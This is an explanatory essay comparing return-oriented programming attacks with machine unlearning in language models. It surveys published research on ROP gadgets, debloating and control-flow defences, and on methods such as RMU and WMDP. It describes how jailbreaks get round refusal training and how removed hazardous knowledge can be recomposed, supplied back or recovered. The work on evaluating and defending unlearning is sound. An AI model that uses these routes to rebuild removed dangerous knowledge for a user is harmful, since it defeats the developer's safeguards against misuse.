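# Return-Oriented Programming and Machine Unlearning: Can Removed Dangerous Knowledge Be Rebuilt From What Remains?

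## Deleting functions and deleting knowledge: the background

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Return-oriented programming (ROP) is a way to attack a computer program without adding any code to it. The attacker chains together short fragments of code that the program already contains. Both raise the question of whether, after someone removes a dangerous part from a large and useful whole, the remaining parts can do what that part did.

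A developer may want a language model that can tutor students in biology and help engineers with programming, but that lacks knowledge of one dangerous topic within those fields. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get around it with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to avoid the refusal. Unlearning is meant to protect better by removing the dangerous knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model no longer has that knowledge.

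*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how standard unlearning methods degrade benign science along with the hazardous topic, because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. A developer who wants to keep the benign science therefore has to leave much related knowledge in the model, and a determined user might rebuild the removed topic from it.

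### Code that is already there

A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as opening a file, when other code calls it. A shared library is a collection of functions that many programs load into memory, so programmers don't have to rewrite those functions for each program. On Unix systems, nearly every program loads the standard C library, libc.

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) describes two tasks for an attacker who finds a flaw in such a program. The attacker must take over the program's flow of control and then make the program do what the attacker wants. The classic attack does both with a single input. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards on the stack, a working area of memory. If the programmer forgot to check the length of some input, an overlong input can overwrite that address. The same input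 carries the attacker's own machine code into memory, and the new address points to that code. When the function finishes, the program jumps to the attacker's code and runs it with all of the program's permissions.

Defenders responded with a rule called W⊕X, under which a region of memory may be writable (W) or executable (X), but never both. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or". Injected code arrives as data in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. An early version by a programmer known as Solar Designer covered only the stack. The PaX project later brought the full rule to Linux, AMD and Intel added support for it to their processors, and Microsoft adopted it in Windows XP.

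Attackers responded by using code that was already in memory instead of injecting their own. In a return-into-libc attack, which Solar Designer was also the first to suggest, the attacker overwrites the return address with the address of a libc function and places that function's arguments on the stack. By arranging the stack more carefully, the attacker can run several functions in sequence. W⊕X does not prevent this, because libc's code is meant to be executable.

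Many defenders still thought W⊕X was useful, for two reasons that Shacham gives. First, a chain of function calls runs in a straight line, without the branching that injected code allows. Second, the attacker can call only the functions that are present, so the maintainers of libc might limit the damage by deleting the ones most useful to attackers. One candidate was "system", which runs any command a program passes to it. Attackers used it often and Unix background services seldom did, so deleting it seemed likely to hinder attacks while disrupting little legitimate software. Shacham's paper refuted both reasons with an attack that chains fragments of existing code, known as gadgets, and calls no functions.

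### What unlearning does to a model

Unlearning began as a tool for privacy. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the word to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. They attribute most of the early work to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that their data be deleted even after a company has trained a model on it. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains the examples to preserve.

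The cleanest response to such a demand is to discard the model and train a new one without the forget set. If D is all the training data, D_forget is the forget set and A is the training procedure, retraining yields A(D ∖ D_forget), where the backslash means "with this part taken out". Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs give slightly different models, and A(D ∖ D_forget) is a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning is any procedure whose results follow that same distribution. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard, and that a model's refusal to answer does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

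Hardly anyone can meet it for a large model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates exact unlearning as computationally infeasible at that scale, and finds the overhead prohibitive even for schemes that divide the training data into portions in advance to make later deletions cheaper. Approximate unlearning settles for less: it starts from the existing model and tries to land close to the retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues quote a common way of saying how close. Let θ be the parameters of the trained model, the numbers that training sets, and let U(θ) be the model after unlearning. For every set R of possible models,

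Pr[A(D ∖ D_forget) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(θ) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. The numbers ε and δ say how far apart the two distributions may lie. If both are zero, the distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

Most methods for language models aim at something easier to compute. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents it as a stand-in for retraining, and Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write it as

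L(θ) = L_forget(θ; D_forget) + λ · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here L is the loss, the number the method minimizes by adjusting θ. The first term, L_forget, is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The second, L_retain, is low when the model still does well on the retain set, D_retain. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the retain term. A large λ protects general ability but risks removing too little, while a small λ removes more but risks damaging general ability. The simplest choice for L_forget is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget set. This method is crude, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that it tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge, which is why developers pair it with a retain term.

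Neither term measures whether the forget set follows from the retain set. If two retained facts together imply a removed one, minimizing L_retain trains the model to keep both.

Exact unlearning does not settle the matter either, because a retrained model can still get forgotten examples right by generalising from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a collection of shapes. A model trained on the rest still classifies the removed circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it fails on the star because few stars remain. They call the narrower goal of matching a model retrained without specific examples "untraining", and would reserve "unlearning" for the wider goal of matching a model never trained on any example of the concept. A developer worried about a dangerous topic wants the wider goal but can seldom list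 every relevant example in a training set. Even if the developer could list and remove them all, the model would keep the general knowledge from which someone might work the topic out.

### The 2024 starting point: WMDP and RMU

Much of the work on removing dangerous knowledge starts from a test and a method that Li and colleagues released together in 2024.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. Because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and had experts remove sensitive items. They read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They consider a high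 score weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence of steps.

WMDP measures components, with the expectation that removing them makes it harder to build whatever someone would make from them. This is reasonable if the components are rare and specialised. Li and colleagues chose primarily offensive components because many others have legitimate uses. Components with everyday uses stay in the model, and a low WMDP score gives little information about what a user could build from those.

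The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Li and colleagues first choose a random direction u and hold it fixed. For text from the forget set, the loss is

L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²,

where t is a token, M_updated(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model under adjustment, and c is a constant that sets the size of the target. Minimising this pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large and meaningless value that later layers cannot use. For ordinary text the loss is

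L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²,

where M_frozen(t) is the activation of the original, unchanged model. Minimising that keeps the model's processing of ordinary text where it was. The two losses add up as in the general formula, with the letter α in place of λ.

The forget set consisted of research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets closer to the subject, but RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common, since similar text risked teaching the removed material again. RMU brought WMDP scores in both fields close to chance. The models kept most of their college-level biology and computer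 science, as Li and colleagues intended, but lost much of their introductory virology and computer security, which were closer to the removed topics.

They also acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three of a model's layers.

### How removed knowledge can come back

Obfuscation is one of three explanations for why a supposedly absent ability reappears. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and experiments that do not distinguish between them are hard to interpret.

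Leftover knowledge is target knowledge that a model still stores after unlearning but no longer gives when asked directly. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the harmless example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. General knowledge of history rules out absurd dates but is not enough to choose between those two. If a model has unlearned many such facts and later answers most questions about them correctly, after training that never mentions them, the answers must have been in its parameters all along.

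Deeb and Roger define this formally, treating the true answer as a random variable Y. An unlearning procedure U has fully removed the fact if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Someone who inspects U(θ), the parameters after unlearning, would then learn nothing about which answer was true. They apply the definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge, which keeps inference from affecting the measurement.

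Recomposition is the rebuilding of removed knowledge from other knowledge and skills that the model was meant to keep. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using an invented family. A model unlearns the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it still gives two other facts when asked: Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Together, these facts imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. (The inference would fail for a stepchild, but Wu and colleagues assume it holds for their invented families.) Recomposition can work even if no trace of the original fact remains in the model's parameters.

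In other cases, the retained facts make the forgotten one likely but not certain. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), the forgotten fact is that Mount Fuji is a volcano, and the retained ones are that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, though meteorites form them too. Sometimes the retained ingredient is mostly a skill. Zhao and colleagues suppress a model's recall of a classic algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and then give it a programming task that calls for the algorithm, so the model has to reinvent it.

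Outside supply means bringing the removed knowledge back through the prompt, a document or a search tool. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has perfectly unlearned the concept of a tiger. It still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for other animals such as zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat restores the concept, and the model can then reason about tigers. This is only partly outside supply, because the user provides the definition but the model already has the features in it. Pasting in an encyclopedia article about tigers would be a purer case.

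Exact unlearning of everything on a topic would by definition eliminate leftover knowledge. It would not prevent outside supply, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. Nor would it prevent recomposition, since a model that never saw the topic would still have the material to work it out. Better removal methods can therefore eliminate leftover knowledge but not the other two problems, unless developers widen the forget set to include the supporting knowledge and so lose some of the usefulness they wanted to keep.

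### The comparison as a hypothesis

The ROP comparison predicts only one of these three routes, recomposition. When a maintainer deletes a function from libc, its code is gone, but ROP can do the function's work with code that libc keeps for other purposes. It needs neither a hidden copy of the function nor code from outside. Leftover knowledge would be like a function whose name was removed from the library's index while its code stayed in the file. Outside supply is closer to code injection, the older attack that W⊕X was designed to stop.

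Applied to language models, the hypothesis is that a model can still reconstruct a topic its developer has removed if it keeps broad knowledge of the field and the ability to reason about it. This would be possible even if its parameters held nothing of that topic and nobody supplied it from outside. The model would use reasoning to combine the facts and skills it retains, much as an attacker chains gadgets together.

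The hypothesis is false if it means that all removed knowledge can be rebuilt. No amount of reasoning from retained facts will show that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. It is still unclear which dangerous topics can be rebuilt, like the family relationship, which cannot, like the founding date, and how much effort rebuilding takes.

The risk also depends on who does the rebuilding. In ROP, the attacker works out the chain and the hijacked program runs it. The family example can work the same way, since Wu and colleagues describe an adversary who extracts the two retained facts and draws the conclusion personally. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model has to do the reasoning. Developers have more to fear from a model that does the reasoning, because a novice needs the model more than a user who can already combine the pieces.

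No published study appears to test this hypothesis under the name of return-oriented programming. Barez and colleagues describe a similar risk without mentioning ROP, warning that a model may reconstruct removed abilities by "recombining retained benign knowledge". Their list of things evaluators should check includes whether a model could rebuild security exploits from basic programming concepts. They describe reliably detecting such reconstruction as an open problem, and common unlearning tests do not measure it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) observes that TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks built on fictitious biographies and memorised text, test whether a model still gives the target information and remains useful, but not whether it could reconstruct the target from related knowledge. A method can therefore score well on both benchmarks while leaving all of that related knowledge in the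 model.

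## What Shacham showed in 2007: removing functions from the library does not help

Before Shacham published, defenders already knew that return-into-libc attacks could get past W⊕X. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, which replaces Shacham's original paper, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012), including Shacham, could only guess why the industry still adopted W⊕X so widely. Shacham had already suggested that people thought these attacks allowed only straight-line execution and that defenders could limit them by deleting functions from the library. The 2012 paper adds that designers may simply have expected W⊕X to make attacks somewhat harder.

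The function "system" looked easy to delete because programmers find it hard to use safely on untrusted input. Slides from a 2008 Black Hat talk, *Return Oriented Programming*, give removing "system" as an example of why people thought return-into-libc was easy to defeat.

Shacham's attack uses pieces of code much smaller than a function. The argument for removing functions assumes that a function is the smallest thing an attacker can use, in which case every deletion would leave the attacker with fewer options.

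### Fragments of two or three instructions

A libc function can contain hundreds of machine instructions. Shacham's building blocks often contain just two or three. Each block does one small job, such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers, and ends in a return instruction, which a function normally uses to go back to the code that called it. A return makes the processor read the next address from the stack and continue from there. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of blocks, so that the return at the end of each block starts the next one.

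Attackers had used short fragments before, but only to support calls to library functions. A fragment might load a value that a libc function needed, and the function would then carry out the attacker's operation. Shacham's attack calls no functions. He used the word "gadget" for a group of stack entries that performs one complete operation, even if it draws on several fragments. *Systematic Analysis of Defenses Against Return-Oriented Programming* (Skowyra, Casteel and colleagues, 2013) uses it for the fragment itself.

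Some fragments are the last few instructions of functions, put there by the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Others exist by accident. On Intel's x86 processors, instructions vary in length and nothing in memory marks where each one begins. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" in "address", or "head" in "theaddress". Likewise, a processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions from the ones the compiler produced. These accidents are common because a random string of bytes will probably decode as a series of valid x86 instructions.

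The ordinary return instruction is a single byte. Shacham found that byte 5,483 times in the 975,626 bytes of libc that he could assign to named functions. It was an actual return in 3,429 of those places and part of another instruction, usually one particular kind of addition, in the other 2,054. More than a third of the places where a fragment could end were therefore accidental.

### What the search of libc found

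Shacham wrote a program to search GNU libc 2.3.5, the version of the library supplied with the Linux release Fedora Core 4. The program examined the file without running it. It searched about 1.2 million bytes of executable code in 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable fragments. Shacham then chose a small subset of them by hand.

Shacham tried to avoid using fragments that the compiler had deliberately produced, so that his result would not depend on particular functions that a maintainer could delete. This made his task harder than an attacker's, because an attacker could use those fragments too.

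The chosen fragments cover memory access, arithmetic and logic, branching, and system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Many of these operations were not available in a convenient form. Shacham found no good fragment for multiplication, but addition and logical operations can simulate it. He found one basic logical operation only in a version that handles a single byte, so he applied it four times to cover a four-byte number. Some fragments also had side effects that he had to work around.

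Branching was harder. A processor's ordinary branch instructions change which instruction it runs next, but in this attack the order in which fragments run depends on the position in the attacker's list. Shacham therefore built branching out of arithmetic, combining several fragments to make a comparison and use the resulting number to determine whether to skip ahead in the list. No single fragment in his set could do this, but the combination means the attack doesn't have to run the same steps in the same order every time.

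With branching, the set is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. As a demonstration, Shacham used fragments to open a command shell, a program that runs whatever commands the user types, from inside a deliberately vulnerable program. Attackers had often done this by calling the libc function "system", but Shacham's version called no libc functions.

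However, computation alone can't open a file or start a shell. For that, the attacker needs at least one fragment that passes control to the operating system. Shacham made an exception to his rule for this fragment and used code that the compiler had intended. He argued that needing a system call is a milder requirement than needing a specific function such as "system", because nearly all useful programs make system calls. Skowyra and colleagues reached a similar view using a logical model of these attacks. To get from ROP to complete malicious programs without injected code, they had to add only a gadget for making system calls to the model.

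### The thesis and its conditions

Shacham generalised from this one library. His thesis was that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough useful fragments for an attacker who controls the stack to make the program perform arbitrary computation.

Shacham did not say how large the body of code must be. His evidence came from one version of one library, plus a preliminary look at Microsoft's C library that he described as promising. His thesis is therefore a conjecture about what large amounts of code are likely to contain, and it does not cover small programs.

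The attack also requires the attacker to control the stack. Shacham set aside how an attacker takes over a program's flow of control and examined only what the attacker can do afterwards. Gadgets are harmless in a program with no flaw that lets an attacker in. The attacker also has to know where the gadgets are in memory, which is why some later defences move code to unpredictable addresses.

Shacham restricted his claim to x86 because he relied heavily on accidental fragments, which appear when the processor starts reading in the middle of an instruction. MIPS, a different processor design, has none of them because every instruction is 32 bits long and must begin on a 32-bit boundary.

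Shacham considered whether x86 code could get the same protection. McCamant and Morrisett had proposed a way to align x86 instructions, but code compiled that way could not call libraries compiled in the ordinary way and might run more slowly. Shacham expected such a scheme to hinder his attack but not necessarily prevent it, because the endings of ordinary functions might supply enough fragments.

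He also doubted that a compiler could solve the problem by avoiding accidental return bytes. A fragment could still start in the middle of one instruction and end at a genuine return. Besides, x86 has four forms of the return instruction, so the compiler would have to avoid four of the 256 possible byte values.

### The same result on other processors

A year later, Shacham and three colleagues tried the attack on SPARC, a Sun Microsystems processor design whose instructions, like those of MIPS, have a fixed length and alignment. They concluded in *When Good Instructions Go Bad* (Buchanan, Roemer et al., 2008) that the attack was more general, and a greater threat, than Shacham had realized.

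Roemer and colleagues assembled another Turing-complete set of gadgets from the C library of Sun's Solaris operating system, using only instructions that the compiler had intended. The library was about 1.3 megabytes and contained more than 4,000 places where a function returns. SPARC restricted them far more than x86 had, because it handles the stack in a more structured way, but they judged the final attack to be no less powerful.

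They then automated the work with a compiler that translates a simple programming language into gadgets. Their first SPARC attack had taken more than 12 hours to build by hand, and the compiler cut that to about 15 minutes. In a more elaborate test, they used 152 gadgets to make a vulnerable program generate and sort ten random numbers.

These results led them to widen the thesis to any sufficiently large body of code on any processor and operating system. By then other researchers had extended ROP to several more designs, including PowerPC and ARM, which most smartphones use. Checkoway, Davi and colleagues (2010), in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, had also built Turing-complete sets on x86 and ARM from fragments that behave like returns but contain no return instruction. Gu and Shacham (2020), in *No RISC No Reward*, found a Turing-complete set in a version of GNU libc for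 RISC-V, a newer open-source design.

Accidental fragments therefore made the attack easier on x86 but were not essential to it. Each of these results covers particular code on a particular processor. Together they make the general statement credible for large standard libraries, but nobody has proved it. They also don't show whether a much smaller body of code contains enough gadgets, a question that later measurements of code removal address.

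### Why deleting functions failed

Libc functions perform computation and make system calls, and Shacham's gadgets can do both. One Turing-complete set of gadgets can therefore replace any function a maintainer deletes, as long as the remaining code is enough to supply the set, so Shacham did not have to show how to replace "system" and every other function individually. This works because a few simple operations can express all other computations. It is not obvious that general knowledge has the same property.

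Most attackers need much less. Roemer and colleagues note that on ordinary systems an attacker can reuse existing code only to switch off the memory protection, then run injected code. They think Turing completeness without injected code matters in practice only on machines where nobody can switch the protection off, such as the iPhone and one model of voting machine. Skowyra and colleagues report that real malware normally used ROP only to disable the protection. To test whether ROP could do more, they built five kinds of malicious program entirely from libc fragments. All five worked as simple sequences without loops, so even complete attacks did not need the full power Shacham had demonstrated.

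By 2014, Microsoft was finding return-oriented techniques in more than 90 percent of the exploits aimed at its products, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Expert Accepts Test-of-Time Award for Introducing Return-Oriented Programming* (2017). The figure may include older methods, because Roemer and colleagues note that many researchers had begun to use the term "return-oriented" for any attack that reuses existing code.

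Deletion can also break legitimate programs, because the useful fragments are scattered through code that other software depends on. In *On the Expressiveness of Return-into-libc Attacks*, Tran, Etheridge and colleagues (2011) found the same obstacle with whole functions. They showed that the older return-into-libc attack is also Turing complete, contrary to the earlier belief that it could only run in a straight line, without branching.

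Tran and colleagues avoided "system" and other functions that a security measure might remove, and relied instead on the side effects of ordinary functions. On Windows, for example, they added numbers with a function meant for moving a rectangle across the screen. Existing software needs these functions, so maintainers cannot simply remove them. The method was much slower than an ordinary program, taking 419 seconds in one test instead of 0.19. Tran and colleagues accept that removing functions from applications that don't use them is a general defence against such attacks. But it is difficult to know in advance which functions an application will use, and the defence fails if the application needs the same functions as the attacker.

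Skowyra and colleagues found that even if someone stripped libc of every useful function, attackers could still build working malware from functions in other common libraries, including ones used by the Apache web server and the Firefox browser. Those libraries offer file and network access because the programs that load them need it.

Neither libc nor these other libraries contain the attack itself. UC San Diego reports that Shacham compares the attacker to a kidnapper who makes a ransom note from letters cut out of magazine headlines. In ROP, the attacker likewise decides which fragments to run, in what order and on what data, and sends those decisions to the program as input. This input can be large. The sorting program that Roemer and colleagues built needed just over 24 kilobytes, none of it new machine code.

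A defender who inspects the library will therefore find nothing that looks like an attack. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the SPARC work, said in Dark Reading's *Security and Return-Oriented Programming*, "Simply keeping out bad code is not sufficient to keep out bad computation." In a UC San Diego news release on the same work, the researchers said that if other defences fail, defenders might have to judge how a program behaves while it runs instead of classifying code as good or bad in advance.

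## What later code removal achieved, and which defences worked better

Later tools delete far more than the few risky functions Shacham had in mind. These tools debloat programs, which means they remove code that users do not need, often to improve security. Their developers hoped that removing so much code would leave attackers with too few gadgets. Shacham's thesis does not rule this out, because it covers only sufficiently large bodies of code.

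### Fewer gadgets, many of them new

Several developers of debloating tools counted gadgets before and after removing code, and reported a drop as success. In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) tested whether a lower count makes a program safer. They used two tools to make 21 reduced variants of 13 software packages. With their own tool, CARVE, they made three versions each of four packages, including libcurl, a library for transferring data over networks. The mildest reduction removed some minor features, and the most aggressive left only a small core. With CHISEL, which deletes code step by step and checks that the program still does what the user specified, they made one version each of nine small utilities, such as the archiving program tar.

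The gadget count fell in every variant, by as little as 2 percent in some and by 84 percent in tar. But Brown and Pande compared the gadgets themselves and found that many of those in the variants were not in the original programs. In the reduced version of tar, 57 percent of the functional gadgets, which carry out computation, were new. The share of new gadgets was at least 33 percent in every variant and more than half in 10 of the 21.

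Debloating introduced new special-purpose gadgets, the rarer fragments that make system calls or keep a chain of gadgets running, in 14 variants. Most of these replaced gadgets that debloating had destroyed, so only four variants ended up with more gadgets of any special-purpose type. Eight variants lost at least one type completely, and seven of those lost all their system-call gadgets. That loss is a real obstacle for an attacker who can use only the program's own code. However, Brown and Pande did not scan the shared libraries that a program loads, and libc contains its own system-call gadgets.

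The new gadgets are a side effect of recompiling. A compiler rearranges instructions to make the program faster, and its choices depend on the surrounding code. Brown and Pande removed eight lines of source code from one libcurl function, including a branch that had divided the machine code into three blocks. Without the branch, the compiler merged the blocks and could reorder instructions across them. This eliminated one gadget and introduced two new ones, so the shorter function contained more gadgets than the original.

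Other deletions have similar effects. If a deletion leaves a variable with only one possible value, the compiler may calculate results in advance and drop the instructions that calculated them. It may also copy a short function into the place that calls it, or restructure a loop. On x86 processors, these changes also alter the accidental fragments. This side effect depends on how compilers arrange code, so it has no obvious counterpart in unlearning.

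### What the surviving gadgets can do

A new gadget is not necessarily a useful one, and losing a thousand gadgets need not hurt an attacker. Someone who wants to add two numbers needs only one gadget that adds. Brown and Pande therefore proposed measuring how many kinds of operation the surviving gadgets can perform, which they call expressivity. If G is the set of gadgets and C is a list of the operations an attack needs, then

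expressivity = the number of operations c in C that at least one gadget in G can perform.

They used three lists of required operations that other researchers had drawn up. A practical ROP attack needs 11 kinds of operation, and Turing completeness needs 17. The practical attack needs fewer because it only has to switch off the memory protection before running injected code. The third list has the 35 kinds needed for a practical attack that also works when the operating system places code at unpredictable addresses.

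The following selection from Brown and Pande's results shows how loosely the gadget count tracks what an attacker can do.

| Reduced program | Fall in gadget count | New gadgets among those remaining | Operations for a practical attack (of 11), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| tar | 84% | 57% | 5, then 3 |
| rm | 72% | 52% | 3, then 3 |
| grep | 36% | 72% | 5, then 3 |
| libcurl, aggressive | 40% | 58% | 9, then 10 |
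| Bftpd (a file server), conservative | 5% | 35% | 6, then 7 |

The file-deleting program rm lost almost three-quarters of its gadgets. It kept every operation on the practical list but lost some on the other two. The aggressive version of libcurl lost 3,766 gadgets but gained an operation. Of all 21 variants, four gained operations on at least one list, two showed no change on any list, and the other 15 lost operations without gaining any. Debloating therefore usually reduced what the gadgets could do, especially in the small utilities.

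None of the programs had all 11 operations by itself, either before or after debloating. This does not make them safe, because a real attacker would have more gadgets available than Brown and Pande counted. Their scanner considered only short gadgets that end in a return, and it left out libraries. Their figures are better evidence of how debloating changed each program than of whether anyone could attack it.

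In one case, removing less code gave a better result. The conservative version of libcurl had gained a system-call gadget and new operations. Brown and Pande restored support for two families of network protocols and rebuilt it, which left it with fewer system-call gadgets than the original and able to perform fewer of the 35 operations.

Developers would make the same mistake with unlearning if they judged it by how many facts a model has forgotten. Recomposition depends on whether the remaining facts and skills still cover each step needed to work out the dangerous facts, and a few general facts and skills might be enough.

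In a larger comparison, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) ran ten tools on 20 programs. On average, debloating made little difference to the expressivity of the gadgets or to how easily an attacker could chain them. They considered only one average change in expressivity significant, and it was for the worse. In four complex programs, the tool TRIMMER added an average of 3.5 of the 11 practical operations per program.

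### Cutting too much and too little

Many of the reduced programs also failed to work properly. On the ten more complex programs, only 22 percent of the attempts by Brown and colleagues produced a program that could pass a basic performance test. They then took 90 reduced programs that had passed and compared each with its original on the same inputs. Twenty-five crashed or made errors. Thirty-nine of the other 65 still had features that the tool was supposed to remove.

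That left 26 sound results. Twenty came from tools that remove only library functions the program never calls, and six from tools that also try to remove features. Deleting unused code is much easier than removing a feature from code that other features share. Brown and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate the failures, since they had developed two of the ten tools and one of their own produced no usable programs.

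These tests could catch only the errors that their inputs triggered. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, instead compared the tools' output with correct versions made by hand. They chose 11 programs and one task for each, such as decompressing files with gzip. Two people independently removed the code that each program did not need for its task. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

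Let P be the code in the original program, K the code in the hand-made version and T the code that a tool leaves. With the backslash again meaning "with this part taken out", the two kinds of error are

false removal = |K ∖ T| / |K|

false retention = |T ∖ K| / |P ∖ K|.

The vertical bars count units of code. False removal is the share of necessary code that the tool deleted, and false retention is the share of unnecessary code that it kept.

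Bilal and colleagues tested eight tools, though they could assess one of them, RAZOR, only by inspecting its output. Tools that decide what to keep by running tests removed far too much code. BLADE removed 94 percent of the necessary lines from the text editor sed. Across the 11 programs, it removed an average of 71 percent of necessary lines, and CHISEL removed 73 percent.

Tools that analyse the code without running it made the opposite error. OCCAM removed no necessary functions but kept, on average, 80 percent of the unnecessary ones. LMCAS kept every unnecessary function in five of the ten programs it could process. Bilal and colleagues counted lines for the first group and functions for the second, so their percentages are not directly comparable. One hybrid tool, Cov_A, fell in between, with 29 percent false removal and 57 percent false retention by lines.

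The test-based tools fail because tests rarely run code that matters only when something goes wrong. BLADE removed the check that makes rm skip the current and parent directories. When BLADE ran its tests on the half-reduced program, rm deleted a directory of basic system programs from the test environment, and the process crashed. BLADE also removed the locks that stop parallel parts of the sorting program from corrupting shared data. More tests would not fully solve this, because some error-handling code runs only when the operating system fails, for example due to a faulty disk, and no input to the program can cause that.

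Code left behind by mistake can be dangerous too. Cov_A was supposed to remove everything from gzip except decompression, but it left part of the compression code in place. If a user asks this version to compress a file, it deletes the original without producing a compressed copy.

An unlearning method faces a similar trade-off between its forget and retain terms. The record of code removal in software gives some reason to expect that a method with good results on a fixed set of tests will still have left in some dangerous knowledge and removed some useful knowledge.

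### The case for removal

Debloating clearly helps when the deleted code contains the flaw that would have let an attacker in, because removing the flaw stops the attack however many gadgets are left.

Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019), in *Less is More*, measured this benefit in four popular web applications written in PHP. They traced 69 known vulnerabilities to the code responsible for them, then exercised each application with tutorials, automated browsing, random clicks and vulnerability scanners, and removed every function that had not run. This cut the applications' code by 46.8 percent on average.

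The deletions removed 12 of 20 vulnerabilities from the database tool phpMyAdmin but only 2 of 20 from the blogging software WordPress. Most of the WordPress flaws were in core code that every site uses. Azad and colleagues also tried eight working attacks against the reduced applications. Four failed, but both attacks on WordPress still succeeded.

PHP has its own form of gadget chaining, in which attackers combine pieces of an application's existing code. Three of the applications contained a total of six packages with publicly known chains, and removing unused functions broke the chains in all six. This is better than the results for compiled programs, but Azad and colleagues tested only known chains and did not search the remaining code for new ones, so an attacker might still find one.

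Brown and colleagues are sceptical of counting removed vulnerabilities as a measure of debloating. If a flaw is known, installing the fix usually takes less work and is less risky than debloating. If it is unknown, debloating helps only when the flaw is in code the user does not need, and nobody can tell whether it worked. They accept that removing an unknown flaw is a real benefit, but they could not measure it.

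They did find one consistent security gain. An ROP attack fails if the gadgets are no longer at the addresses it lists, and in 109 of their 136 reduced programs, no gadget was still at its original address. An attack written for the original program would therefore not work on these versions. An attacker who obtains a copy of the reduced program can search it for gadgets and build a new attack, so debloating makes an attack harder without preventing it. It adds the most work when different users run differently reduced versions, because the attacker has to repeat the process for each one.

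### Checking where the program goes next

Other defences leave the gadgets in the program but restrict how an attacker can move between them. Control-flow integrity is the general name for checks that a program follows only the routes its developers intended.

A shadow stack protects returns. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes Intel's version, which is part of a set of processor features called Control-flow Enforcement Technology. When a program calls a function, the processor saves a second copy of the return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. When the function finishes, the processor compares the two addresses and raises an error if they differ. An ROP attacker can still fill the ordinary stack with gadget addresses, but the first one will not match the protected copy, so the processor detects the attack regardless of how many gadgets the program contains.

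Arm processors protect returns by calculating a short code from the return address and storing it in unused bits of that address. Before the function returns, the processor checks the code and raises an error if someone has tampered with the address.

The closest equivalents for a language model are safeguards that monitor its inputs and outputs, but their task is harder. A processor has an exact record of where each function should return, but there is no such record of which facts a model may combine, so a monitor has to assess whether a line of reasoning is dangerous.

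Shadow stacks do not check jumps, and Checkoway and colleagues had already built gadget sets that contain no return instructions. Intel therefore pairs the shadow stack with indirect branch tracking, which covers jumps and calls whose destinations the program works out as it runs. The compiler puts a special instruction at each legitimate destination, and the processor raises an error if one of these jumps or calls lands anywhere else. Arm has a similar feature. These checks rule out jumps into the middle of a function, including jumps to accidental fragments. An attacker may still be able to redirect a jump to the wrong marked destination, because the processor checks only that the destination is marked.

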